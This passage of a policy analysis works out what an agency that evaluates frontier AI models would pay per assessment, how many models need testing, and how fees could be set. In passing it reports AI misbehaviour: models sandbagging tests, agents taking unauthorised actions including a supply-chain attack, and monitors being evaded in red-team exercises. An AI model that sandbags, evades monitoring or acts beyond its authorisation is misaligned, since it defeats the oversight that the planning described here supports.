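The last item would pay for fewer than four researchers and managers, so $5 million is tight. A larger agency would presumably spend more on tests and research, so its fixed costs are higher.

The next table shows how many assessments of each kind a budget covers in a year if the agency does only that kind. The figures for benchmark passes are rounded, and the others are rounded down to whole assessments.

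| Depth and unit cost | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass, low | 1,250 | 7,500 | 31,000 |
| Benchmark pass, central | 360 | 2,200 | 9,000 |
| Benchmark pass, high | 140 | 840 | 3,500 |
| Pre-release assessment, low | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| **Pre-release assessment, central** | **17** | **87** | **348** |
| Pre-release assessment, high | 3 | 15 | 62 |
| Company-level assessment, low | 32 | 164 | 657 |
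| Company-level assessment, central | 11 | 56 | 224 |
| Company-level assessment, high | 1 | 8 | 35 |

Even the smallest budget pays for a benchmark pass on every new frontier model in a year, with money left over. If the agency only runs benchmarks, it would do better to spend the rest on more benchmarks for each model or on repeat runs.

The central figures for pre-release assessments look optimistic next to what existing organisations achieve. Dividing each whole budget by the fully loaded costs of METR ($2.7 million per report) and AISI ($5.9 million per model) gives:

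- $10 million: 2 to 4 models
- $50 million: 8 to 19 models
- $200 million: 34 to 74 models

The high-cost row falls inside all three ranges, while the central row is about five to ten times as high as these figures. The agreement with AISI isn't independent evidence, since the 150 weeks came from AISI's own headcount, but METR's figure also supports the high-cost row. A new agency should therefore plan on that row unless it intends to do much less research than METR and AISI.

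The table below shows how much each assumption, changed on its own, affects the number of pre-release assessments the $10 million agency can fund each year. The central estimate is 17.

| Assumption | Range | Models a year |
|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks per assessment | 20 to 150 | 24 to 4 |
| Cost per person-week | $4,000 to $10,000 | 29 to 14 |
| Fixed costs | $3 million to $7 million | 24 to 10 |
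| Computing per assessment | $20,000 to $100,000 | 19 to 14 |

The number of person-weeks per evaluation has the largest effect on how many models the budget covers, changing it by a factor of about six, but it also has the least published evidence behind it. Computing costs matter least at present, but if they tripled each year, as in the previous section's projection, the same $5 million would cover only three models in the third year, even at 30-odd person-weeks each.

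### When staff or time run out first

The formula assumes that an agency can turn money into finished assessments whenever it likes. It also needs enough people at the right time, which sets a second limit:

**assessments per year = teams × working weeks ÷ weeks per assessment**

Suppose a team of five spends six weeks on each assessment. In a working year of 45 weeks, one team can complete 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 assessments. The $50 million agency can afford 87, so it would need 12 teams, or 60 people. That is more than twice METR's technical staff.

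If the agency managed to recruit only four teams, the limits would be:

- Money: $25 million ÷ $287,000 = 87 assessments
- Staff: 4 × 45 ÷ 6 = 30 assessments
- Spent on 30 assessments: 30 × $287,000 = $8.6 million
- Left over: $16.4 million

The agency could spend some of the remaining money on higher salaries or contractors, but a planner who looked only at the first line would promise almost three times as many assessments as the agency could deliver.

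Releases also come in bunches. Epoch AI's table of language models shows that eight companies released new models between 7 and 24 April 2026: Z.ai (GLM-5.1), Meta (Muse Spark), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7), xAI (Grok 4.3 Beta), Moonshot (Kimi K2.6), Alibaba (a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max), OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro).

The four teams could take on one model each. They would finish about six weeks later, when the other four models would already be on sale or free to download. To assess all eight before release, the agency would need eight teams, or 40 people, costing about $14 million a year. Those people could complete 60 assessments a year, more than an agency with 40 major models to assess would need. Most of them would have had no new model to test in January 2026, because the table lists only one release that month, Kimi K2.5.

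A warning before release is most useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back a published model. In April these included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a reason for an agency not to leave them until last, even though anyone can download and test them after release.

Company-level assessments are easier to schedule because they don't depend on a release date. Epoch AI's table lists models from nine developers for the year to June 2026. If each assessment takes 11 weeks, as METR's investigation of Anthropic's research did, one team can do four a year, and three teams could cover all nine developers. At the high cost of $2.8 million, for a permanently embedded team, the $50 million agency could cover eight of them. Four of the nine are Chinese companies, which may not let a Western agency in.

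### How many models need assessing

The number of assessments needed depends on which models the agency must assess. Under the narrowest rule considered here, it would assess a model only if the model set a new record for overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's benchmark results into one score, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks, which suggests around seven records a year.

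A direct count gives the same answer. Between July 2025 and June 2026, new models raised the top score on seven dates:

- August 2025: GPT-5
- October: GPT-5 Pro
- November: Gemini 3 Pro
- December: GPT-5.2 Pro
- February 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex
- March: GPT-5.4 Pro
- April: GPT-5.5 Pro

Where a company released two versions together, or two companies released models on the same day, the list gives only the higher-scoring one. METR's list of model evaluation reports includes only the first of these seven, so following even this rule would require more full reports than METR published in that period.

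The rule also depends on very small differences in score. A strict record rule would have skipped Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because it scored 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.29. The uncertainty interval for each score is about 11 points wide, so the scores don't show which model is more capable. The agency also can't apply the rule until someone has run the benchmarks.

Some laws instead go by the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their providers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

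There doesn't seem to be an official count of the models above this threshold. Epoch AI had identified 33 by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

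Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They projected the total computing that developers will use for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in earlier years. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 FLOP, a threshold from a US framework issued at the end of the Biden administration, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148, up from two. Over those 3.7 years, the average number of new models a year would be:

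- Above 10^25 FLOP: (165 − 30) ÷ 3.7 = 36, with a range of 20 to 75
- Above 10^26 FLOP: (81 − 2) ÷ 3.7 = 21, with a range of 12 to 39

Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, so these averages understate later demand. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth, from about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 to 235 in 2030. Steady exponential growth between those dates would give about 118 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

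A threshold can also rise with the frontier. If it covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. An agency could plan around this much more easily. But a model of a given size eventually drops out of scope, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

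All these forecasts count only models that Epoch AI considers notable, so they probably miss some smaller ones. Epoch AI also counts models built on the same training run as a single model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 are one entry, though a safety agency would probably have wanted to test both.

The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its capability too. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. Its capability score is 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5 came out eight months earlier and took perhaps seven times as much computing to train. Developers often don't publish the training figure, which leaves no good estimate. When Epoch AI checked its method of inferring the figure from benchmark scores, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

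The broadest rule would cover every major release, including updates and open-weight models. Epoch AI's capability table has 52 models released between July 2025 and mid-June 2026, counting different settings of the same model once and leaving out two systems marked as unreleased. At least 14 are open-weight. Nine are small versions with "mini", "nano", "Flash" or "Haiku" in their names, and three are "Pro" versions released on the same day as the standard model. Removing those 12 leaves 40 major releases. The real number is higher because the table's last entry is from 16 June, so it misses later releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month.

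The next table gives the annual budget needed to assess every model under each rule, again assuming that half the budget goes on fixed costs. It uses the medians of Kumar and Manning's forecasts, with 15 models for the relative threshold.

| Rule | Models a year | Budget at $287,000 each | Budget at $1.6 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability record | 7 | $4 million | $22 million |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | 15 | $9 million | $48 million |
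| Above 10^26 FLOP | 21 | $12 million | $67 million |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 36 | $21 million | $115 million |
| Every major release | 40 | $23 million | $128 million |
| Every version in Epoch AI's table | 52 | $30 million | $166 million |

The $4 million figure for fixed costs is too low, because test suites and security staff alone cost $3.7 million in the earlier breakdown. If fixed costs are $5 million, seven assessments would require a budget of about $7 million.

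An agency with a $10 million budget can assess all the models that set capability records only if each assessment costs less than about $700,000. With $50 million, it can assess the models near the frontier even at the high cost, and every major release at the central cost. Only the $200 million agency could assess every version in the table at $1.6 million each, and it would need about 170 people working only on these assessments (52 × 150 ÷ 45).

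### Screening everything and examining a few

An agency that can't assess every model in depth could run cheap tests on all of them and examine only those that look dangerous. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes such a procedure, Flash-HELM, which Perlitz and colleagues designed for HELM. It runs cheap evaluations first and saves the expensive ones for the top candidates.

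The article also gives the highest cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, as of April 2026, for a pass through each of several benchmarks. Four of the cheaper ones would make a reasonable first screen:

- ScienceAgentBench: $77
- TAU-bench Airline: $180
- CORE-Bench Hard: $510
- SciCode: $625
- Total: about $1,400

Screening costs about $5,400 per model, including half a person-week of staff time at $7,900 a week, or $280,000 for all 52 models. The $10 million agency would have $4.7 million left, enough for 16 assessments at the central cost or almost three at the high cost. Screening all 52 would cost about as much as one central-cost assessment, which seems well worth it. A newer model might cost several times as much to run, but the total would still be modest.

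The screen could pass a model it should have flagged. These four benchmarks test data analysis, customer service, scientific programming and the reproduction of published results, so a model unusually good at cyberattacks might not stand out. Suppose five of the 52 models deserve an assessment and the screen has an 80% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags all five is 0.8^5, or 33%, and on average it misses one a year. An agency could reduce that risk by adding a few short tests for each dangerous capability and setting a low threshold for flagging models, but it would then have to examine more of them.

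A model might also deliberately perform worse on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it, but most cheap screens include none of them. Reading the transcripts closely enough to notice sandbagging would use up much of the money a cheap screen saves.

When an agency evaluates open-weight models, it can reuse some of its earlier work on closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. An agency that had assessed those closed models would already have a rough idea of what the open ones could do, and could check only whether they had caught up. But the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so agencies are getting less advance warning. AISI's figure also covers only cyber tasks. And an agency would learn little from the earlier assessment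 about how an open model behaves after someone has modified it, a kind of change that the closed model's developer could partly prevent.

### Lighter checks for updates

Many of the 40 major releases are updates of models that an agency would already have assessed. Suppose half of them are, and that checking an update costs a quarter as much as a full assessment:

- Full assessments for all: 40 × $287,000 = $11.5 million
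- Lighter checks for half: 20 × $287,000 + 20 × $72,000 = $7.2 million

This saves more than a third of the marginal cost. The difficulty is deciding which updates are small. Epoch AI's scores show that version numbers are little help:

| Update | Change in capability score | Time since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.2 | 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | +3.9 | 4 weeks |
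| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | +5.9 | 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | +0.8 | 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +2.0 | 6 weeks |

OpenAI's standard models gained 8.6 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 equaled roughly half a year of progress, though the version number rose by only 0.1. An agency that gave Opus 4.6 a light check because of that small change in number would have made a serious mistake.

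It would be safer to screen every update and do a full assessment when the score rises by more than, say, two points. The scores are uncertain by more than that, so the agency would sometimes choose wrongly. The screening would also miss updates that weaken the safeguards without changing capability. A quick retest of known jailbreaks would catch some of these.

A developer's own account of what counts as a new model may not settle how many models an agency needs to evaluate. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviews the training data summaries that the AI Act requires. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary may legally cover both, unless Sol differs enough to count as a separate model. An agency that used the same reasoning to assess only Luna could miss whatever OpenAI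 had added to Sol.

### Sharing results in a common format

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that several groups often pay for the same test. A company runs a set of benchmarks on its model, a university group repeats part of the set, an auditor runs it again, and a journalist may pay for a fourth run to check the published scores. Most publish a single score without the record of each task that the next group would need to build on the work.

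Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, provides a shared format for these records and software that converts results from common testing tools, including AISI's Inspect. With full records, an agency could study how a model failed without paying to run it again, and could spend its money on new tests or more repeats.

According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. Sharing could save a lot for an agency that mostly runs benchmarks, because computing makes up $14,000 of the $22,000 central cost. But computing makes up only $50,000 of the $287,000 cost of a pre-release assessment. If other groups' records replaced half of the runs, the agency would save $25,000, or 9%, and would spend some of that on checking the records.

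AISI's optstop tool has the same limitation. It keeps running a test while the result is still uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Halving the computing bill this way would also save about 9% of the cost of an assessment.

Sharing results has risks and limits. If the first group used a poor scaffold or a low token limit, everyone who relied on its results would underestimate the model's capabilities. A regulator that took its results from the developer would lose the independence that was the reason for testing the model. Evaluators can't publish full transcripts of tests on biological weapons or unpublished software vulnerabilities, so the most sensitive results would have to stay within a small group of institutes. Before a release, there may be nothing to share because nobody else has the model yet.

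### Dividing the work between institutes

Several governments now have institutes that test frontier models. These institutes could, for example, divide the work by the risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026): weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. According to the Commission, the AI Office already splits some of its outside work this way, and its call for tenders on AI safety has a separate lot for evaluating agents.

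Suppose four institutes have $10 million each and the central costs apply. If they don't coordinate, they will probably all choose the most prominent models, and 17 models will each get four assessments. If they divide the models between them, they can cover 4 × 17.4 = 69. Dividing the risk areas instead gives the same number at first, because each institute does a quarter of the work on every model. But each then needs only one test suite instead of four:

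- Fixed costs: $5 million − 3 × $470,000 = $3.59 million
- Marginal cost per model: $287,000 ÷ 4 = $72,000
- Models covered: ($10 million − $3.59 million) ÷ $72,000 = 89

That is more than enough for all 52 models in Epoch AI's table. At the high cost of $1.6 million, the same calculation gives 16 models, compared with 12 if the institutes divided the models. Four small institutes together could therefore cover the models near the frontier.

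The real gain would be smaller. Each of the four institutes would still have to negotiate access and publication with the developer, even though it did only a quarter of the testing. The developer would have to support four sets of testers at once, perhaps on one shared connection. If one institute lost its access or its funding, nobody would test for the risk it covered. Institutes that specialize in one area would also find it hard to take over another at short notice.

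Some dangers also span more than one area. The AISI evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations was a cyber test. In October 2026, AISI followed up by analysing why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which is a question about loss of control. An institute responsible only for cyber might have stopped at recording the model's capabilities. Someone would have to read transcripts from all four institutes to notice these dangers, and the budget should include that person's time.

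Institutes can also work on the same tests together. AISI and the US institute CAISI jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. Joint evaluations cover fewer models than dividing the models between institutes would, but each institute can catch the other's mistakes. That may be worth the extra cost for the few models that look most dangerous, while the institutes divide up the rest.

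## Whether the model is the right unit to budget by

The $10 million agency in the previous section could afford 17 pre-release assessments of models or 11 assessments of companies. Counting models works well for risks that begin when the public gets access to a model, such as customers using it for cyberattacks, but much less well for risks from a company's own use of AI. An agency would probably do best to budget in assessors' working weeks and divide them between models and companies.

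### The case for counting models

A release has a name and a date, so anyone can check whether an agency tested GPT-5.6 Sol before it went on sale. A legislature would find it much harder to check whether the agency understands how OpenAI uses AI internally.

Companies also organise their own safety procedures by model. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, adds safeguards if it does, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum thinks outside assessments are particularly valuable for models near or past a threshold.

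Decisions about market access usually concern one model too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the AI Act and sees a risk of serious damage. The Commission would want evidence about that model to justify such an order.

Costs are also easier to compare when the unit is the model. Two institutes that run the same tests on the same model with the same limits should have similar costs, and if they don't, they can find out why. Reviews of Anthropic and Meta may have much less in common, because the companies use and monitor their models in different ways.

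### What a model count leaves out

The previous section showed that the number of models in one year could be 40 or 52, depending on how an agency counts small and "Pro" versions. Even if everyone agreed on the list, assessing one model would not be a fixed amount of work. Running the cyber suite priced earlier costs $3,550 with five runs per task, or $35,500 with ten runs and a more expensive model, and both count as assessing one model. A test with a low token limit would be cheaper still, but it could badly underestimate the model's capabilities.

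An agency that has to report a high number of models therefore has a reason to use low limits and pick easy cases. For example, it could test a few open models that need no negotiation with the developer and put off the one closed model that would take half a year of staff time.

A more serious problem is that some models do their most important work before release, or are never released. According to The Indian Express, the AI systems behind Anthropic's faster research were unreleased when METR investigated the company in autumn 2026. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. An agency that waited for a release announcement would have had no reason to look at them.

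Seeing those models changed METR's estimate somewhat. In its technical report on Haiku 5.5, a released model, Anthropic had said that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying it had included data from new, unreleased models. Anthropic's figure is well within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But without access to the company, METR could not have known whether the unreleased models would change the estimate a little or a lot.

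### METR's case for assessing companies

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR accepts that testing before release works well for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the user, but a test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms if the company has already been using the model for months.

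METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than a release. A company can withdraw a model from sale and stop using it internally, but as long as it keeps the model's files, someone could steal them. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also wanted them to keep testing before release, which it called probably necessary but insufficient.

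By autumn 2025 this had become a plan to assess each company "as an entity" and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. In its progress report for September to November, METR said its evaluation of GPT-5 had inspired the change. It planned to draw on evidence of AI's real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies.

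The company can be a better unit to budget by than the model for this risk, as the four-company pilot in early 2026 shows. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Tests of a model can provide much of the evidence about means. But opportunity depends on whether the company would notice a rogue deployment, so the same model could have very different opportunities at different companies.

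METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past Anthropic's monitors, which no benchmark score shows. Some of its evidence came from a researcher who did get past them while acting as a misbehaving model. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could read a model's reasoning.

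METR says the breadth and access of the pilot let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It calls periodic company assessments "much more promising" than assessments of one model at release. This is METR's opinion of its own work, in a report addressed to its supporters, and it concerns misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Company reviews may not be better for every risk. For example, release still matters most if the worry is that strangers will use a model to design a weapon.

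### The limits of the pilot

Any participant could withdraw silently from the pilot, so the public can't tell whether only four companies started or a fifth joined and left. A company with something to hide has the strongest reason to leave, and if one did, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

When a participant redacted information about itself, METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

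METR acknowledges that it did some of this because it depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. But a regulator would need to compare companies to decide which to examine first. It would also need a public list of participants from the start, so people would notice if one withdrew.

Infobae reports that Anthropic's heavy redactions in the later investigation make the public rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from a government agency that can protect secrets.

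### Why company reviews still need model tests

A document review can establish what a company intends to do, but not whether its systems work. The Frontier Model Forum represents AI companies, so it isn't a neutral judge of outside scrutiny, but it rightly makes this point about "holistic reviews", in which an outsider checks the reasoning behind a company's safety claims. Such reviews describe one point in time, and without hands-on testing the reviewer is less likely to find new ways around the safeguards.

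The criticism applies to METR's lightweight reviews of Anthropic's risk reports much more than to the pilot, for which METR ran its own tests. An agency that moved from models to companies would therefore still have to build and maintain tests, so assessing nine developers instead of 40 models would save much less than it might expect.

A periodic review can also miss what happens between reviews. The pilot's window closed on 16 March 2026, and METR's work at Anthropic began 149 days later, on 12 August. Between those dates, eight companies released new models in April alone, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The August investigation covered only the pace of Anthropic's research, so it did not repeat the pilot for the other three companies.

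More frequent reviews would help only to a degree. If an agency reviewed each company twice a year for four weeks at a time, it would cover eight weeks out of 52. A model released just after one review ended would wait 22 weeks for the next. METR has dealt with this by continuing to evaluate individual models between its company-level exercises.

### What the law requires in Illinois and Europe

Illinois uses the company as the unit for its audits. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. California and New York have no such requirement.

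Some of the law's requirements do apply to individual models, though. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also submit periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition covers harm that could happen before release.

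The audits may involve very little testing. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the auditor must evaluate whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. A company could pass by following its own procedures, even if those procedures used weak tests, so an Illinois audit may not replace the kind of assessment METR does.

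The audit also moves most of the expense from the state to the developer, which has to hire the auditor, but the state still needs staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one. The developer has limited incentive to pay for a thorough audit, because the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the earlier estimates for a company-level assessment ran from $152,000 to $2.8 million.

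The European Union's AI Act uses the model as its unit. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" to check a provider's compliance with the Act if the information it supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The article does not require the Office to test any particular number of models, so the budget for these evaluations is a political choice.

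In practice, a European evaluation could look a lot like a company review. Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can then request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

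Under the same regulation, the Commission can specify the speed and capacity of the connection, so that evaluators don't have to share one that is too slow. It can also appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's access agreements and Epoch AI's paid work for developers wouldn't automatically disqualify them, but the requirement could shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

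### How nuclear and drug regulators count their work

In January 2025, METR contrasted ordinary products with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where rules apply long before anything reaches the public. Nuclear and drug regulators also count their work in different ways.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, counts days in the field. In recent years its inspectors have spent roughly 14,000 days a year there, including travel and rest. The number describes effort and says nothing about how many problems the inspectors found. It also doesn't measure cost, because it excludes the people who analyse samples and satellite images. The IAEA's regular budget for this work is more than €150 million a year, so a rough calculation gives:

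- €150 million ÷ 14,000 days = about €11,000 per day in the field

That is far more than an inspector's daily pay. An AI agency that counted only the days its staff spent at a developer's office would likewise underestimate its costs. Countries pay shares of the IAEA's budget rather than a daily rate, so a country has no financial reason to keep an inspection short. But the IAEA's standard agreement limits routine inspection to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor.

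The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies for each hour its staff spend on a licence application or inspection. The rate was $318 for the 2025 financial year. It comes close to the real cost of the work, because the NRC adds its overheads to staff pay and divides the total by the hours that staff spend directly on regulation. Converted to a 40-hour week, the rate is higher than any used for assessors so far:

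- One week: 40 hours × $318 = $12,720
- A 30-week assessment: 30 × $12,720 = about $382,000
- A 150-week assessment: 150 × $12,720 = about $1.9 million

The NRC's rate is 60% higher than the central estimate of $7,900 for a person-week, partly because it includes general running costs, which the earlier calculations counted separately as fixed costs. Billing by the hour has the advantage of charging more for difficult applications than for easy ones. However, applicants can't be sure of the final bill, and high bills can discourage small companies. Congress has since told the NRC to leave most overheads out of the rate for developers of advanced reactors, which cuts their rate by more than half.

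The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges a fixed fee for each application to sell a new drug. In the year to September 2026, the fee was about $4.68 million for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. The FDA calculates the fee by taking a fifth of the total revenue it is supposed to raise from drug companies and dividing that by the number of applications it expects. Annual fees on drugs already approved raise the other four-fifths. The fee is therefore not based on the hours that any one review takes. If companies submitted fewer applications, it would rise even if each review took the same amount of work.

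(Both US regulators revise their fees every year, so a planner should use the latest notices.)

The FDA's system suggests a way to fund an AI agency without making its income depend on the number of releases. Suppose the $10 million agency raised a fifth of its budget from 40 major releases and the rest from nine developers:

- Fee per release: $2 million ÷ 40 = $50,000
- Annual fee per developer: $8 million ÷ 9 = about $889,000

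If releases fell by half, the agency would lose $1 million that year and could still pay most of its staff. If it charged only per model, it would lose $5 million. A flat fee of $889,000 would be trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious burden for a small developer, so the agency might base the fee on revenue instead.

### One budget in three units

The $10 million agency has $5 million left after its fixed costs. Using the central costs from the previous section, it could plan its year in any of the three units.

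Budgeting by model, the agency can do 17 pre-release assessments at $287,000 each, which covers about 43% of the 40 major releases. If developers released 60 models instead, the share would fall to 28%. The plan includes no work on models that companies use only internally.

**By developer.** Reviewing all nine developers at $445,000 each would cost $4 million. The four Chinese developers may refuse, in which case the agency could review the other five and assess some individual models, including open-weight models from the four that refused:

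- Five company reviews: 5 × $445,000 = $2.2 million
- Left for models: $2.8 million ÷ $287,000 = nine assessments

The $445,000 may be too low. METR told donors that its risk assessment work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. If METR had spent all of that on assessing the four companies in the pilot, each would have cost $1.25 million. METR also did other assessments that year, which would lower the figure, but it paid for research on capabilities and monitoring from separate funds, which would raise it. At $1.25 million each, the agency could review four companies and no individual models.

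**By assessor-week.** The agency sets aside $800,000 for computing and spends the other $4.2 million on people. At $7,900 a week that pays for about 530 weeks, or 12 people. It could divide their time like this:

| Work | Assessor-weeks | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Four company reviews, 50 weeks each | 200 | $200,000 |
| Seven full assessments of record-setting models, 30 weeks each | 210 | $350,000 |
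| Quick screens of 40 releases, half a week each | 20 | $56,000 |
| Four attempts to fool a company's monitoring, 6 weeks each | 24 | Small |
| Reserve for incidents and unexpected releases | 76 | $194,000 |
| **Total** | **530** | **$800,000** |

The six weeks for testing a company's monitoring come from METR's *Updates*. In October 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research finished a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. At $7,900 a week, their six weeks of work would cost about $47,000, a sixth of the price of a pre-release assessment. A budget that counted only models would leave out this work, although it may be one of the best uses of the money.

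The agency needs the reserve because nobody knows how long an assessment takes. If each full assessment needed 150 weeks instead of 30, the seven in the table would take 1,050 weeks, twice the agency's total budget. An agency that budgets by weeks would still run short, but it would notice during the first assessment that it had used up the planned 30 weeks, and could cut other work before missing several releases. An agency that had promised to cover 17 models would be under pressure to finish each one on schedule, whether or not the staff had found out what they needed to know.

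Weeks also better match the real constraint, which is the shortage of qualified assessors. An extra $1 million buys about 127 assessor-weeks, but only if the agency can find three more assessors.

An agency that budgets by weeks can use up all 530 without finishing anything. It should therefore publish which models and companies it assessed, how many weeks each took and which releases it skipped. Legislators could then see what they had funded, and other planners would get staff figures that evaluators have so far mostly not published.
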